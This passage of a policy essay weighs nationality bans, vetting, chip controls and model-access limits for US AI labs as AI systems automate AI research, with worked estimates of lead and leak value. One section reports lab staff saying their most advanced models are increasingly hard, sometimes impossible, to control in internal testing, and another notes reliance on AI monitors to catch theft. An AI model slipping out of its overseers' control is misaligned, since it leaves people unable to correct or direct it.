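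Scientists in other fields are seeing the same problem. For *AI in Science* (2026), a Google study, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. They mostly put the time back into research, but they also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a strong need to verify AI output. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, describes validation as the new bottleneck in science.

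The proofs are still relevant to AI research. They are strong evidence that AI can do more than rearrange known ideas, since mathematicians had looked for these arguments for decades. Some AI research is also easy to check. For example, researchers can measure whether a program trains the same model in less time. AlphaEvolve, an agent Google DeepMind announced in 2025, improves algorithms of this kind, including ones for training the models it runs on. The proofs are therefore a fairly good guide to how well AI will do at making training software faster, but a much weaker guide to how well it will do at deciding what a lab should work on next year.

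AI systems' current weaknesses may not last. In 2025 Ege Erdil, who co-founded a start-up that aims to automate software engineering, told Transformer that AI was "very far" from doing even fairly simple software tasks alone. About a year later, AI agents did all the engineering for two research projects.

### Signs that a lab no longer needs most of its researchers

Hiring and pay are useful evidence because a lab can exaggerate its automation to investors or play it down to regulators, but it is unlikely to keep paying millions of dollars to people it doesn't need. In 2025, Meta reportedly offered signing bonuses of $100 million to lure researchers from rivals. Tom Davidson, who studies automated AI research at the nonprofit Forethought, told Transformer that the number of top researchers behind the biggest innovations might be only in the "double digits". A lab could therefore still need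 some of its researchers long after it stopped needing most of them.

Wilmers and colleagues found that junior jobs make up a smaller share of Anthropic's technical hiring than before, and that its hiring managers now put more emphasis on independence and judgement and less on technical knowledge. This suggests that AI is replacing some junior work while making experienced people more valuable. It is not yet evidence that the company could carry on without most of its researchers.

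The following would be better evidence, especially if several appeared at the same lab:

- Agents control most of the computing power for experiments, and people rarely stop or redesign the runs that agents choose.
- The lab commits to large training runs on agents' advice, and the results match the forecasts at least as often as when people made the choice.
- Staff spend much less time checking agents' work, and the number of serious mistakes doesn't rise.
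- Progress hardly slows when people are away, for example over a long holiday or after a whole team leaves for a competitor.
- The lab stops replacing researchers who leave, including senior ones, while it spends more on computing power. If it cuts both, it may simply be short of money.
- Pay offers to experienced researchers fall as well. If the lab employs fewer researchers but pays each of them much more, it depends on a smaller group of people, and losing one of them could hurt it more than before.

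## Recalculate for a world where AI systems do most AI research

If AI systems could keep a lab's research going at nearly the same pace without its human researchers, the lab would lose little by excluding some of them. A leak would do more damage, because anyone who stole the lab's best model would also have the system that was developing the next one. The progress lost at home (H) and the rival's gain from excluded people (R) would therefore both fall, while the value of a leak (V) would rise. A ban on foreign staff, which shortened the lead in the earlier calculation, could then lengthen it.

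### Where the argument comes from

In *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that thousands of people could reach the labs' most important secrets, although only a few dozen needed the details of any one breakthrough. He thought the worst case would be China stealing the weights of an automated AI researcher just as the system began to speed up research. China could run copies immediately, and the American lead would vanish even if China had been far behind. He accepted that tight security might slow the labs by 10%, but he thought the United States would be better off making 90% as much progress and keeping it secret than making full progress and having it stolen.

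In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) added nationality to the argument. They interviewed more than 100 specialists, including lab researchers and former intelligence officials. One senior researcher said that well over half of frontier lab researchers were foreign-born and that many were Chinese nationals. Former officials described Chinese pressure that starts with a relative's health care or career and can end in the relative's imprisonment. Most of these sources are anonymous, so outsiders can't check what they said.

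The claim that people will matter less comes partly from the labs' staff. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) found some support for the letter's premise that the companies were close to fully automating their research.

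Aschenbrenner wanted strict vetting, constant monitoring and work in secure rooms. Harris and Harris wanted the government to "vet, clear, and hire" the best people from abroad. Neither concluded that labs should exclude foreigners. Harris and Harris also reported that China pressures US citizens of Chinese origin. Someone who wants a ban has to show that it would work better than vetting once AI does most of the research.

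### A stolen model as a research workforce

A rival that steals an AI system that can do research can run as many copies as it has chips for. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, gave the example of 10,000 agents working around the clock and noted that labs have discussed running hundreds of thousands.

Automation would also make each month of lead worth more. Suppose AI systems supply nine times as much research labour as people do, so the total is ten times the human labour. If a, the responsiveness of progress to labour, is still 0.5, research runs about 3.2 times as fast. Better methods have been halving the computing power needed for a given result about every eight months, so a rival eight months behind needs twice as much as the leader. If methods improved 3.2 times as fast, a rival eight months behind would need about nine times as much.

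To value a theft over two years, suppose the rival starts six months behind and still relies on people, while American labs now work m times as fast as before. Measured in months at the new, faster pace, the rival starts 6/m months behind. Over the next two years it makes 24/m months of progress while the American labs make 24. If it steals the AI researchers and can run as many of them, it ends up roughly level instead of far behind. The theft is therefore worth:

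**V = 24 − 18/m**

With no automation, m is 1 and V is six months, the value used in the earlier comparison of rules. With m at 3.2, V is about 18 months. Dean Ball considered speed-ups from 20% to tenfold in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026). V would be 9 months at the low end of that range and 22 months at the high end.

The rival needs chips to gain this much from a theft. The same theft would be worth about 9.5 months if the rival had enough chips to run a third as many copies, and about five months if it could run a tenth as many. Harris and Harris similarly argued that America could keep its lead after a theft if it had more computing power for running models. Aschenbrenner was less confident because he thought China might be able to build data centres faster.

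V would be larger still if AI progress kept accelerating without more chips or people. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has argued that in such a world "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" (quoted in Whitfill and Wu, 2025, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*). Two recent estimates differ on how close that world is.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculated that self-sustaining acceleration would require each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many benchmarks, to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared was 9%. They thought this was probably too high, though the figure seemed to be rising. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, found self-sustaining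 acceleration in 49% of simulations but warned against reading that share as a probability. The 18-month figure used here assumes that the pace rises only once.

### The total ban, recalculated

The calculation below repeats the earlier one for a rule excluding all foreigners, with AI labour at nine times human labour and a leak worth 18 months. These inputs are illustrative, like the earlier ones.

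1. After hiring replacements, the labs lose 25% of their human research labour, as before. People now supply only a tenth of all research labour, so if AI and people are substitutes, the labs lose 2.5% of the total. Over 24 months, with a at 0.5, H is 0.3 months.
2. China's labs gain 8.5% more human labour. If they have automated as much as the American ones, that is 0.85% of their total, and R is 0.1 months. If they still rely on people, R is about 0.3 months at the faster pace, which barely changes the result.
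3. The chance of a damaging leak (p) is still 50%, and the ban still removes half of it (c). The leak is worth 18 months, so S is 0.5 × 0.5 × 18, or 4.5 months.
4. The lead changes by 4.5 − 0.3 − 0.1, a gain of 4.1 months. In the original calculation, the same rule shortened it by 2.7.

Suppose instead that AI and people are complements. Every project includes some work that only people can do, and AI labour is so plentiful that projects are always waiting for that work. Losing a quarter of the people then slows research as much as it did before automation. H is 3.2 months, R is 1.0, and the lead grows by only 0.3.

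The table also shows what happens if most leaks now come by other routes, so that the ban removes only 10% of the risk.

| Rule and assumptions | H | R | c | S | Change in lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total ban, substitutes | 0.3 | 0.1 | 50% | 4.5 | +4.1 |
| Total ban, complements | 3.2 | 1.0 | 50% | 4.5 | +0.3 |
| Total ban, substitutes, other routes open | 0.3 | 0.1 | 10% | 0.9 | +0.5 |
| Total ban, complements, other routes open | 3.2 | 1.0 | 10% | 0.9 | −3.3 |
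| Vetting by role, substitutes | 0.01 | 0.005 | 30% | 2.7 | +2.7 |

Automation can reverse the answer, but the ban is clearly better only if AI can replace the missing people and foreign staff are still a major source of leaks. In the case most favourable to the ban, it lengthens the lead by 1.4 months more than vetting does. If AI complements researchers instead of replacing them, vetting lengthens the lead by about 2.5 months and the ban by only 0.3. Other leak routes may also reduce vetting's share of the risk from 30% to 6%, the same proportional reduction as for the ban. Vetting then adds about 0.5 months if AI replaces researchers, the same as the ban, and 0.4 months if AI complements them, while the ban shortens the lead by 3.3 months.

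The complements case probably overstates the ban's benefit, because it keeps V at 18 months. If research can't go faster without more people, a stolen AI workforce will also be short of people to direct it. China has thousands of researchers who could do some of the directing, but the theft would still be worth less than 18 months. If it were worth 12, the ban would shorten the lead by 1.2 months.

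### How much of the research AI can do

Whether people and AI are substitutes depends partly on how many research tasks AI can do at all. Tadepalli criticises the usual economic model of research, in which enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. By that logic, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

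Tadepalli instead divides research into tasks, some of which only people can do. If AI can do few of the tasks, AI labour is concentrated on those, and progress depends on how quickly people finish the rest. If AI can do nearly all of the tasks, people have time to spare and work on some of the same tasks as the AI systems, so losing a person is much like losing any other worker. With nine times as much AI labour as human labour, people start to have spare time when AI can do 90% of the tasks.

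With Tadepalli's model, the formulas for H and R also cover the cases between perfect substitutes and strict complements. The results below are for the total ban and still assume that a leak is worth 18 months.

| Share of tasks AI can do | H | R | Change in lead if c is 50% | Change in lead if c is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.7 | 0.8 | +1.0 | −2.6 |
| 80% | 1.1 | 0.3 | +3.1 | −0.5 |
| 90% | 0.4 | 0.1 | +4.0 | +0.4 |

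These figures use an elasticity of 0.61, Tadepalli's baseline for how well extra work on one task makes up for too little on another. That number comes from a model of the wider economy, not from measurements inside AI labs, and Tadepalli gives a range of 0 to 0.83.

The share of tasks that AI can do could rise quickly. Since 2023, the length of task that leading models can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, has doubled about every 131 days. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that only people could do. At that rate, the human-only share would fall from a half to a tenth in less than eight months. Other plausible assumptions about how work is divided between short and long tasks give about five to 19 months.

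That forecast relies on 96 software and research tasks, and it assumes that AI struggles with a task mainly because of its length. Choosing which line of research should get next year's chips may be hard for a different reason. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested part of this judgement by giving models and 24 human experts eight AI research problems, with 40 hours of computing on one advanced chip for each attempt. The participants designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent did the programming for everyone.

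The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best expert attempts, at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost. The 95% interval for the efficiency ratio is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but the result still suggests that AI systems can design good experiments.

Jaffe and Sherburn's test doesn't show that labs can do without people. They chose the problems and made them easy to check, with quick feedback. They also barred the experts from using AI to design experiments or interpret results. The test therefore compares a model with a person, but a lab deciding whom it can spare would want to know how much a model gains from an expert's direction.

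### When experiments are the bottleneck

If experiments have to wait for chips and a is as low as 0.1, ten times the labour raises the pace of research by only about a quarter.

Excluding people then does less harm, even under complements, with H at 0.7 months and R at 0.2 for the total ban. But a stolen workforce would help a thief less, because a shortage of chips would limit it too, so V falls to about 10 months. If the ban still removes half the risk, it lengthens the lead by 1.5 months, about as much as vetting does, but if it removes only a tenth, it shortens the lead by 0.4 months.

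Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how far labour can replace computing power. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to wages. Their measure, the elasticity of substitution, is the percentage change in a lab's computing power per employee when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing. Labour and computing power are substitutes if the value is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

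Two versions of the same analysis gave opposite answers about whether computing power can substitute for labour. In one, researchers need computing power in general. As its price fell, labs bought so much more of it per employee that wages became a smaller share of their costs. That gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, so labour and computing power look like substitutes.

In the other version, researchers need experiments close to the size of the best current models. Those models grew so much faster than computing got cheaper that the cost of each experiment rose faster than wages. Labs still spent a growing share of their money on computing instead of replacing costly experiments with more staff. That gives an elasticity of −0.10, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. On this reading, more labour adds nothing unless the lab can also run more large experiments.

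The versions conflict because nobody knows how much small experiments reveal about large models. A clever researcher can save a lot of computing power by testing ideas on small models first if the results usually carry over to large ones. If they often don't, even good ideas have to be tested on large models.

The data can't settle this, because Whitfill and Wu had only 27 yearly observations and assumed that every lab always used a third as much computing power for research as for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. An error in the assumed ratio wouldn't matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but changes in it could badly distort the second estimate.

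The first estimate is also sensitive to the choice of data and method. It falls to 1.49 if the data start in 2020. With a different method of pricing computing power, it falls to 0.89, which would make labour and computing power weak complements.

Newer work hasn't replaced these estimates. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that labs randomly give teams different amounts of labour and computing power, perhaps using AI labour to save money. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, so its 49% figure can't be used to judge this bottleneck.

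Tests of AI agents offer some indirect evidence. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), agents that moved to much faster chips did no better, and their score from an automated reviewer slipped from 4.51 to 4.26. Poor experimental design was holding them back. *MLS-Bench* (2026) describes a similar weakness in agents, which generally did worse when they could divide a fixed computing budget between experiments as they liked.

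Both of those tests date from May. They differ too much from TasteVal for a direct comparison, but models seem to have improved since then. On Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks, the leading models' efficiency had been doubling about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, regardless of the computing power used, doubled only every 14.6 months.

If those results carry over to frontier research, better AI labour can partly make up for a shortage of chips. That would reduce the damage from losing human researchers at home. It would also make a stolen model more useful to a country short of chips, because the model could get more out of each experiment.

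### Leaks from an automated lab

The largest gain from the ban depends on foreign employees remaining a major source of leaks, and automation could make them a smaller one. When AI systems do most of the research, less of what a rival wants is in people's heads and more is in model weights, code and logs, which hackers can steal without recruiting an employee.

The records would also be too large for people to review. Lermen's 10,000 agents would produce about a trillion tokens, or word fragments, a day. A thousand people reading full-time could read roughly a ten-thousandth of that. A lab could use other AI systems to look for theft, but it would then depend on those systems to notice it.

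Aschenbrenner also worried that labs would protect the chip clusters that serve customers less carefully than training clusters. He expected labs to want to run automated researchers on the customer-serving clusters because those will probably be larger. Each additional site that runs the model gives thieves another place to steal its weights.

Some of the most alarming claims about spying therefore weaken the case for a ban, because if they are true, c is low. Harris and Harris thought Americans should assume that the Chinese government already knew every algorithmic secret at US labs. They also reported one former OpenAI researcher's claim that two security flaws, used together, would have let someone copy some of the company's most valuable secrets.

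The other routes may stay open for years. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI companies are far from having security that could keep out a determined state, and that reaching that level would slow their research a lot.

But automation could also help a lab close the other routes. If only a few dozen people still needed access, the lab could move its most sensitive work to a guarded site and check everything that left. Closing those routes would raise c for a ban. The lab could also vet a few dozen people much more thoroughly than it could vet thousands.

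### A few people directing many AI systems

Ball imagined a brilliant researcher using many automated junior researchers to try ideas that would once have taken too long to test. He also expected people to keep arguing over which projects should get scarce computing power, because such decisions involve office politics as well as technical judgement. A decision by one of these people, good or bad, would guide the work of thousands of agents.

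In that case, the share of foreigners among all staff is a poor guide to H. If half of the people directing the agents are foreign and the lab can't replace them, the total ban removes half of the labour that limits progress, and H rises from 3.2 months to 7.0. The lead then shrinks by 3.5 months, even with c at 50%, a leak worth 18 months and R unchanged at 1.0.

R could rise as well. A director who moved to China could choose the research priorities for a large AI workforce there, if her new employer had enough chips to run one. Automation would make losing someone like her do more harm, even though it would make most researchers easier to replace.

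Supporters of a ban can reply that AI may learn judgement next, and the TasteVal results suggest that it has already learned some. If people stop adding much even as directors, H returns to about 0.3 months. The case for the ban therefore depends on AI replacing the best researchers as well as the average ones.

### Where automation arrives first

All of these calculations assume that AI already does most of the research. Until that happens, a country still needs people to do it. If foreign researchers are helping American labs automate sooner, a ban adopted too early could delay the automation that was supposed to limit the ban's harm to competitiveness.

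If American labs are two years away from automation at their current pace, the total ban slows them to about 87% of that pace and delays automation by 3.7 months. During those months they could have been working 3.2 times as fast as they do now, so the delay sets them back by about 12 months of progress at the current pace. Cunningham and colleagues similarly warn that small differences in technical skill between developers could turn into large gaps in capability once progress accelerates.

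Talent, chips, electricity and money will all affect which country automates AI research first, and a country with fewer researchers could catch up by stealing the finished system. But a country that loses researchers in the last years before automation can't recover the lost time by excluding people later, when their work matters less.

Adopting the ban one year too early would delay automation by about 1.9 months. Measured at the faster pace, that is more than the ban's 1.4-month advantage over vetting in the case most favourable to the ban.

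## Choose talent policy and controls as research becomes automated

A Chinese lab that wants the skills of a researcher in California has to hire her. Once a model can do research, the lab can rent similar skills over the internet. An American company that sells the lab access to the model is exporting research labour, even though no person, file or chip leaves the United States.

### Model access as an export of research labour

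The formula for R gives a rough value for that access. Suppose a Chinese lab buys enough access to add half as much research labour as it already has. If a is 0.5, it gains 5.4 months of progress at its current pace over two years. An automated American lab working 3.2 times as fast would make the same progress in 1.7 months. Stealing the weights was worth 18 months in the earlier example, because a thief can run as many copies as it has chips for, while a customer gets only what the seller provides. If the American company closes the account after three months, the customer has gained about 0.7 months at its own pace.

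The seller has to know what its customers are doing, which is difficult because fixing a training run looks a lot like fixing any other software. The seller could limit heavy use by customers whose identity it hasn't checked, since someone running research agents day and night uses far more computing power than an office worker. A determined customer could still spread the work over hundreds of accounts.

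Customers can also distill the model. After Americans accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 this way, China's Ministry of Commerce replied in July 2026 that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to a summary of its *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026).

Limits on access make more sense for customers, and vetting makes more sense for employees. A customer in Beijing who directs a thousand of Anthropic's agents is producing research for a Chinese company, so the work itself helps a rival. An Indian engineer in San Francisco who directs as many agents for Anthropic is producing research for an American company, and her work helps a rival only if she passes something on. Under the June 2026 order, Anthropic needed a licence for either of them.

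### What each control stops

| Control on | What it stops | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | A rival running its own copies | Remembered methods, paid access, distillation | Secure sites and slower work for the staff who use them |
| Model access | Renting research labour, some distillation | Stolen weights, customers with false identities | Lost sales, and lost allies if the rule is broad |
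| Chips and rented compute | Large training runs, running many stolen copies | The leaks themselves, chips made in China | Lost chip sales, and perhaps a stronger Chinese chip industry |
| People | Leaks by the employees it covers | Hackers, customers, exempt employees | Lost research, and researchers who join a rival |

Fist and colleagues say labs can't yet stop a well-resourced government from stealing model weights. They want American agencies to agree on security guidelines and test them in a government facility. They cite RAND estimates of $37–50 million for a small trial data centre that could run models securely and $277–345 million for a larger one. Either is cheap compared with losing even a few months of the lead. But such a site would only run finished models. A lab's research clusters are much bigger, and its staff change the code on them every day, so securing them would presumably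 cost far more and slow the staff down.

Chip controls work more slowly, but they limit the damage when other controls fail. In the earlier calculation, a thief with a tenth as many chips as the American labs gained about five months instead of 18. Chip controls also make distillation less useful, because a small model learns less from a large one. And they don't take any researchers away from American labs.

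Fist and colleagues estimate that the United States has about ten times as much AI computing power as China, and that this gives it a lead of roughly eight months. The American advantage in chip production is much larger, at 50 to 100 times. China narrows the gap by buying some American chips legally, smuggling others, ordering from foreign chip factories through front companies and renting chips abroad. The White House has asserted that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand. The November rule on rented chips targeted this practice. It also added licence requirements for five countries, mostly in Southeast Asia, where chips are at high risk of being diverted to China, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*.

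Fist and colleagues think tighter chip controls would add several months to the lead and that stopping distillation would add about seven, a figure from American industry. In the best case, they expect a lead of more than two years. That looks optimistic, because adding seven months to the existing eight-month lead makes fifteen, so chip controls would have to add more than nine.

Rhodium Group, a research firm, forecast how many times more computing power the United States would have than Chinese companies in 2030. In its looser scenario, the US government lets Chinese companies rent chips through American cloud providers.

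| American controls | China's chip production grows slowly | China's chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Loose | 5 times | 3 times |
| Tight | 17 times | 5 times |

Tight controls do better in both columns. But Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive, has argued that they speed up China's efforts to make its own chips. If he is right, and tight controls turn slow growth into quick growth, the ratio in 2030 is 5 either way and the controls achieve nothing by then. They would still help before then, since Rhodium Group expects tight enforcement to double the gap in 2027 from 6 times to 12. Those years could matter most if American labs automate their research before 2030.

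### Satellite sales after 1999

The United States once applied a broad control to an industry it dominated. In 1995 and 1996, Chinese rockets carrying American-built satellites failed, and engineers from the satellite makers Hughes and Loral helped investigate. Members of Congress feared that the engineers' advice had also improved China's missiles. Congress moved commercial communications satellites onto the State Department's list of arms, and from March 1999 an American company needed an arms-export licence to sell a television satellite to Canada.

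American companies then lost much of the market. Their share of worldwide satellite-manufacturing revenue fell from over 60% in the late 1990s to about 40% in the mid-2000s, according to the Satellite Industry Association. The Economist reported in 2008 that it had fallen from 83% to 50%. The French company Alcatel Space advertised satellites with no parts subject to American export controls, which its customers could launch on Chinese rockets.

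People disagree about how much of this decline the rules caused. American companies had just built dozens of satellites for two telephone networks, Iridium and Globalstar, so their share in the late 1990s was unusually high. Telecommunications companies cut their orders after the crash of 2000, and European manufacturers were already improving. In a government survey, American space companies blamed the rules for about $600 million a year in lost foreign sales between 2003 and 2006. Worldwide satellite sales were around $10 billion a year, so a fall of 20 percentage points in the American share was worth about $2 billion a year. On those numbers, the rules explain roughly 30% of the decline. The companies had reason to exaggerate their losses, but they also couldn't count customers who never asked them for a price.

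The security benefit is even harder to measure. China lost launch business and the chance to learn from American engineers, but it kept improving its rockets.

Congress had put the change in a statute, so no president could reverse it alone. A law signed in January 2013 gave the president back the power to do so, and most commercial satellites returned to the Commerce Department's list in 2014. Removing the restrictions on allies had taken 15 years, and exports to China were still banned.

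Frontier AI has fewer foreign suppliers than satellites did, so allied customers can't switch as easily, but they are trying. In *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, the British defence think tank RUSI pointed to a European Commission package on technological sovereignty and a British industry coalition planning a "fully sovereign frontier AI model". RUSI warned that the June order would encourage more such efforts and push poorer countries towards Chinese open-weight models. Singapore's national programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen.

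### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. They are among 40 technologies that the draft would add to China's export catalogue, 14 of them prohibited and 26 restricted, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). China would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on the country's most sensitive data, and of agents that serve defence, core government work or critical infrastructure. It would also ban exports of some designs for stacked AI chips.

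The draft covers running a model overseas if it contains restricted technology. It exempts access through websites, apps, online software services and application programming interfaces (APIs), which let a customer's software send requests to a model. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) suggests this could let companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba keep expanding abroad while the government watches transfers of the technology itself. The draft also exempts anything already public through open-source releases or academic papers. Exporters had to start registering certain transfers the same day, and public consultation closed on 15 November.

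China would let foreigners use its models but control who gets the technology behind them. This is nearly the reverse of the June order, which blocked foreigners from using two models. China's approach would avoid the satellite makers' problem because ordinary customers could still use the models.

But the exemption works only while access to a model is worth much less than the technology behind it. If a Chinese model could run an AI research programme, the draft wouldn't stop an American lab from renting it through an API. This is easier for China to accept because its models are behind and its companies want foreign customers. Still, in July Chinese officials talked with the country's AI companies about limiting overseas access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones.

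### The Institute for Progress's recommendations

In an August report from an American think tank, Fist and colleagues made 23 recommendations for a world where AI research is increasingly automated. None concerns immigration or the nationality of lab staff. To extend America's lead, they want tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, help for companies fighting distillation, a registry of chip sales and better protection for model weights. They also want intelligence agencies to help labs catch spies, partly by dividing up sensitive information so that fewer people see all of it.

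The omission doesn't prove that its researchers oppose nationality limits, but they chose policies that would have little downside, or clear benefits, even if AI research never becomes fully automated. A ban on foreign researchers is a poor choice by that standard, since it does the most harm when people are still essential. Tighter security for model weights meets the standard because labs need protection from hackers in any case.

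They also propose that the government's AI testing centre, CAISI, write guidelines in advance with thresholds for dangerous kinds of automated research. If a lab crossed one, the government would encourage it to move researchers and chips to safety work or to new uses for existing models. A foreign researcher could then change projects without leaving the company or the country.

### If labs keep their strongest models

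Labs may themselves restrict access to their models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that in November 2026 more than two dozen people described a debate inside the two companies about unreleased models. Many employees no longer believed that the strongest ones could be safely released. According to *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models* (Faisal, 2026), staff were considering whether to keep future models for internal use, sell narrower products to a limited group or stop training stronger models. Keeping a model internal wouldn't necessarily make it safe. Faisal reports that the same people said the most advanced models were increasingly hard, and sometimes impossible, to control even during internal testing.

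A nationality limit would affect foreign staff more if the lab's best model were internal-only. A researcher who lost access to Fable 5 in June could still use older models that were nearly as good. But if the internal model is far ahead of anything on sale and does most of the lab's research, barring a researcher from it would be almost the same as dismissing her, because she would have very little left to do.

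The limit would also protect more, because rivals can't distill a model that has no customers, so employees become a larger share of the leak risk. In the earlier example of overlapping leaks, excluding foreign staff lowered the chance of a leak from 60% to 50%. If keeping the model internal halves the 50% chance of a leak by other routes, excluding foreign staff lowers the total chance of a leak from 40% to 25%. With a leak worth 18 months, S rises from 1.8 months to 2.7.

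Allies would lose access regardless of their citizens' immigration status. A hospital in Paris or a bank in Toronto could buy only the weaker products, and an allied government might have no way to test the model that was designing its successors. American labs would stop exporting research labour to Britain as well as to China. Offering allied governments supervised access at a secure site would give them less reason to build their own models, but it would add another place to defend.

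### Who should be let in

A lab could give access to its research model only to American citizens, to American and allied nationals, or to anyone who passes vetting. Suppose the people who direct AI agents are the bottleneck and the lab can't replace them. Half are American, 30% come from allied countries and 20% come from elsewhere. If 5% of the whole group fail or refuse vetting and a = 0.5, the losses over two years are as follows.

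| Who can direct the agents | Share of directors lost | H |
|---|---|---|
| American citizens | 50% | 7.0 months |
| American citizens and allied nationals | 20% | 2.5 months |
| Anyone who passes vetting | 5% | 0.6 months |

With p at 50% and a leak worth 18 months, removing another ten percentage points of the leak risk is worth 0.9 months. The citizens-only rule loses 4.5 months more than the rule that admits allies, so allied nationals would have to account for 50 percentage points of the risk to justify excluding them. That is very hard to believe, even given the case of Klaus Fuchs. Admitting only allies loses 1.9 months more than vetting everyone, so it would have to remove 21 more points of the risk than vetting does. Someone who thinks Chinese intelligence recruits mainly Chinese citizens could defend that figure. A stolen model is probably worth less than 18 months if it needs scarce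 people to direct it, which would raise both thresholds.

If AI can replace the directors too, the choice matters much less. With people supplying only a tenth of research labour, the citizens-only rule loses about 0.4 months more than admitting allies does, and removing an extra four points of risk would justify that loss.

The number of people who can reach a lab's main secrets may matter more than their nationalities. Suppose 2,000 people have access, each is equally likely to leak, and there is a 20% chance that at least one does. Cutting the group to 50 lowers that chance to about 0.6%. Foreign spies would concentrate on those 50, but even if each became ten times as likely to leak, the chance of at least one leak would be only about 5%.

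Limiting access to a very small group is also dangerous because fewer people would notice if the model behaved badly or if executives misused it. Fist and colleagues list concentrated power among the risks of automated research. RUSI argues that outside testers need more access as models become more sophisticated, and it asks who sets the levels of access and how people can appeal. A lab could let only a few dozen people handle the weights while a larger vetted group, including foreigners and outsiders, questions the model under supervision.

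### The people a country would still want

Even if AI did most AI research, people would still have to decide what it should work on and check whether it had done what they asked. Labs would need more security staff because they would have more to protect. Safety researchers would be especially valuable if models improved faster than people learned to control them. Some of these fields are tiny. Fist and colleagues report that, by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on the technology for checking how other companies or countries use their AI chips. An American programme that hired only citizens would exclude many of these few experts.

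The largest demand for talent may come from outside the labs. A hospital needs people who understand both its patients' records and the mistakes a model makes, and a factory needs engineers who can rebuild a production line around AI. These workers need access to a model good enough for the job, but not to its weights or training methods. A broad restriction on model access could stop a German engineer in Ohio from using her employer's software.

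Immigration policy should therefore stay open even if labs bar foreigners from some jobs. A visa that lets a researcher change employers is more useful than one tied to a frontier lab, because automation may end her job there while a hospital or security company still wants her. A longer grace period after a job loss would help keep her skills and her knowledge of the lab's secrets in the country.

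Students matter too, but it is harder to predict which ones will, because someone who starts a doctorate in 2027 may finish after AI has taken over the work she trained for. That is a reason to admit students in many technical fields instead of trying to pick future frontier researchers.

### The timing problem

Excluding foreign nationals too early slows the research that leads to automation, and some of them may never come back. But if the government waits too long, a spy may steal a model worth far more than any available today.

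Adopting the total ban a year too early delayed automation by 1.9 months, which is also the loss measured at the faster pace. In the case most favourable to the ban, it beat vetting by 1.4 months over two years, so adopting it a year too late costs about 0.7 months. By a rough comparison of these earlier figures, officials who have to choose now should adopt the ban only if they are at least 73% sure that AI can already replace the researchers they would exclude. If AI complements researchers, vetting beats the ban, so no level of confidence justifies the ban.

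A mistaken ban is hard to undo. If a ban removed 25% of the labs' labour, and half of that labour stayed away after the government repealed the ban a year later, the labs would lose another 0.8 months of progress in the following year. Researchers who left may have bought homes or started companies elsewhere, or may think US policy could change again.

Delaying restrictions also does permanent damage, but leaked methods do less of it than stolen weights. A researcher who loses access today can't reveal what the lab discovers next year, and much of what she knows will soon be out of date. Stolen weights let a rival start automated research immediately. The government can therefore restrict who copies weights now, since this hardly hinders research, and wait for much stronger evidence before it excludes people from research.

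### Reversible steps

The government could tie each restriction to signs of automation that it has actually observed.

| What officials observe | What they do | How they reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents run some experiments, as at Google DeepMind now | Let very few people copy weights, vet staff by role and fix basic security | Relax individual checks that find nothing |
| Agents control most of the computing power for experiments | Move the research model to a guarded site and cap research use by unverified customers | Raise the caps and admit more staff |
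| Large training runs succeed on agents' advice, and progress barely slows when people are away | Restrict the model to a cleared team that includes allied nationals, and give everyone else other work | Restore access to people who are still employed |
| Labs stop replacing senior researchers, and investigators find that insiders are the main remaining source of leaks | Keep a rival's citizens off the cleared team for 12 months | Let the rule expire unless new evidence supports renewal |

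Keeping people employed makes the third step reversible. If a lab loses access to its best foreign researchers for six months but keeps paying them, and the government protects their visas, most will probably still be there when the rule ends. The lab would pay for work it couldn't fully use, so it might ask the government to share the cost.

### How the triggers could fail

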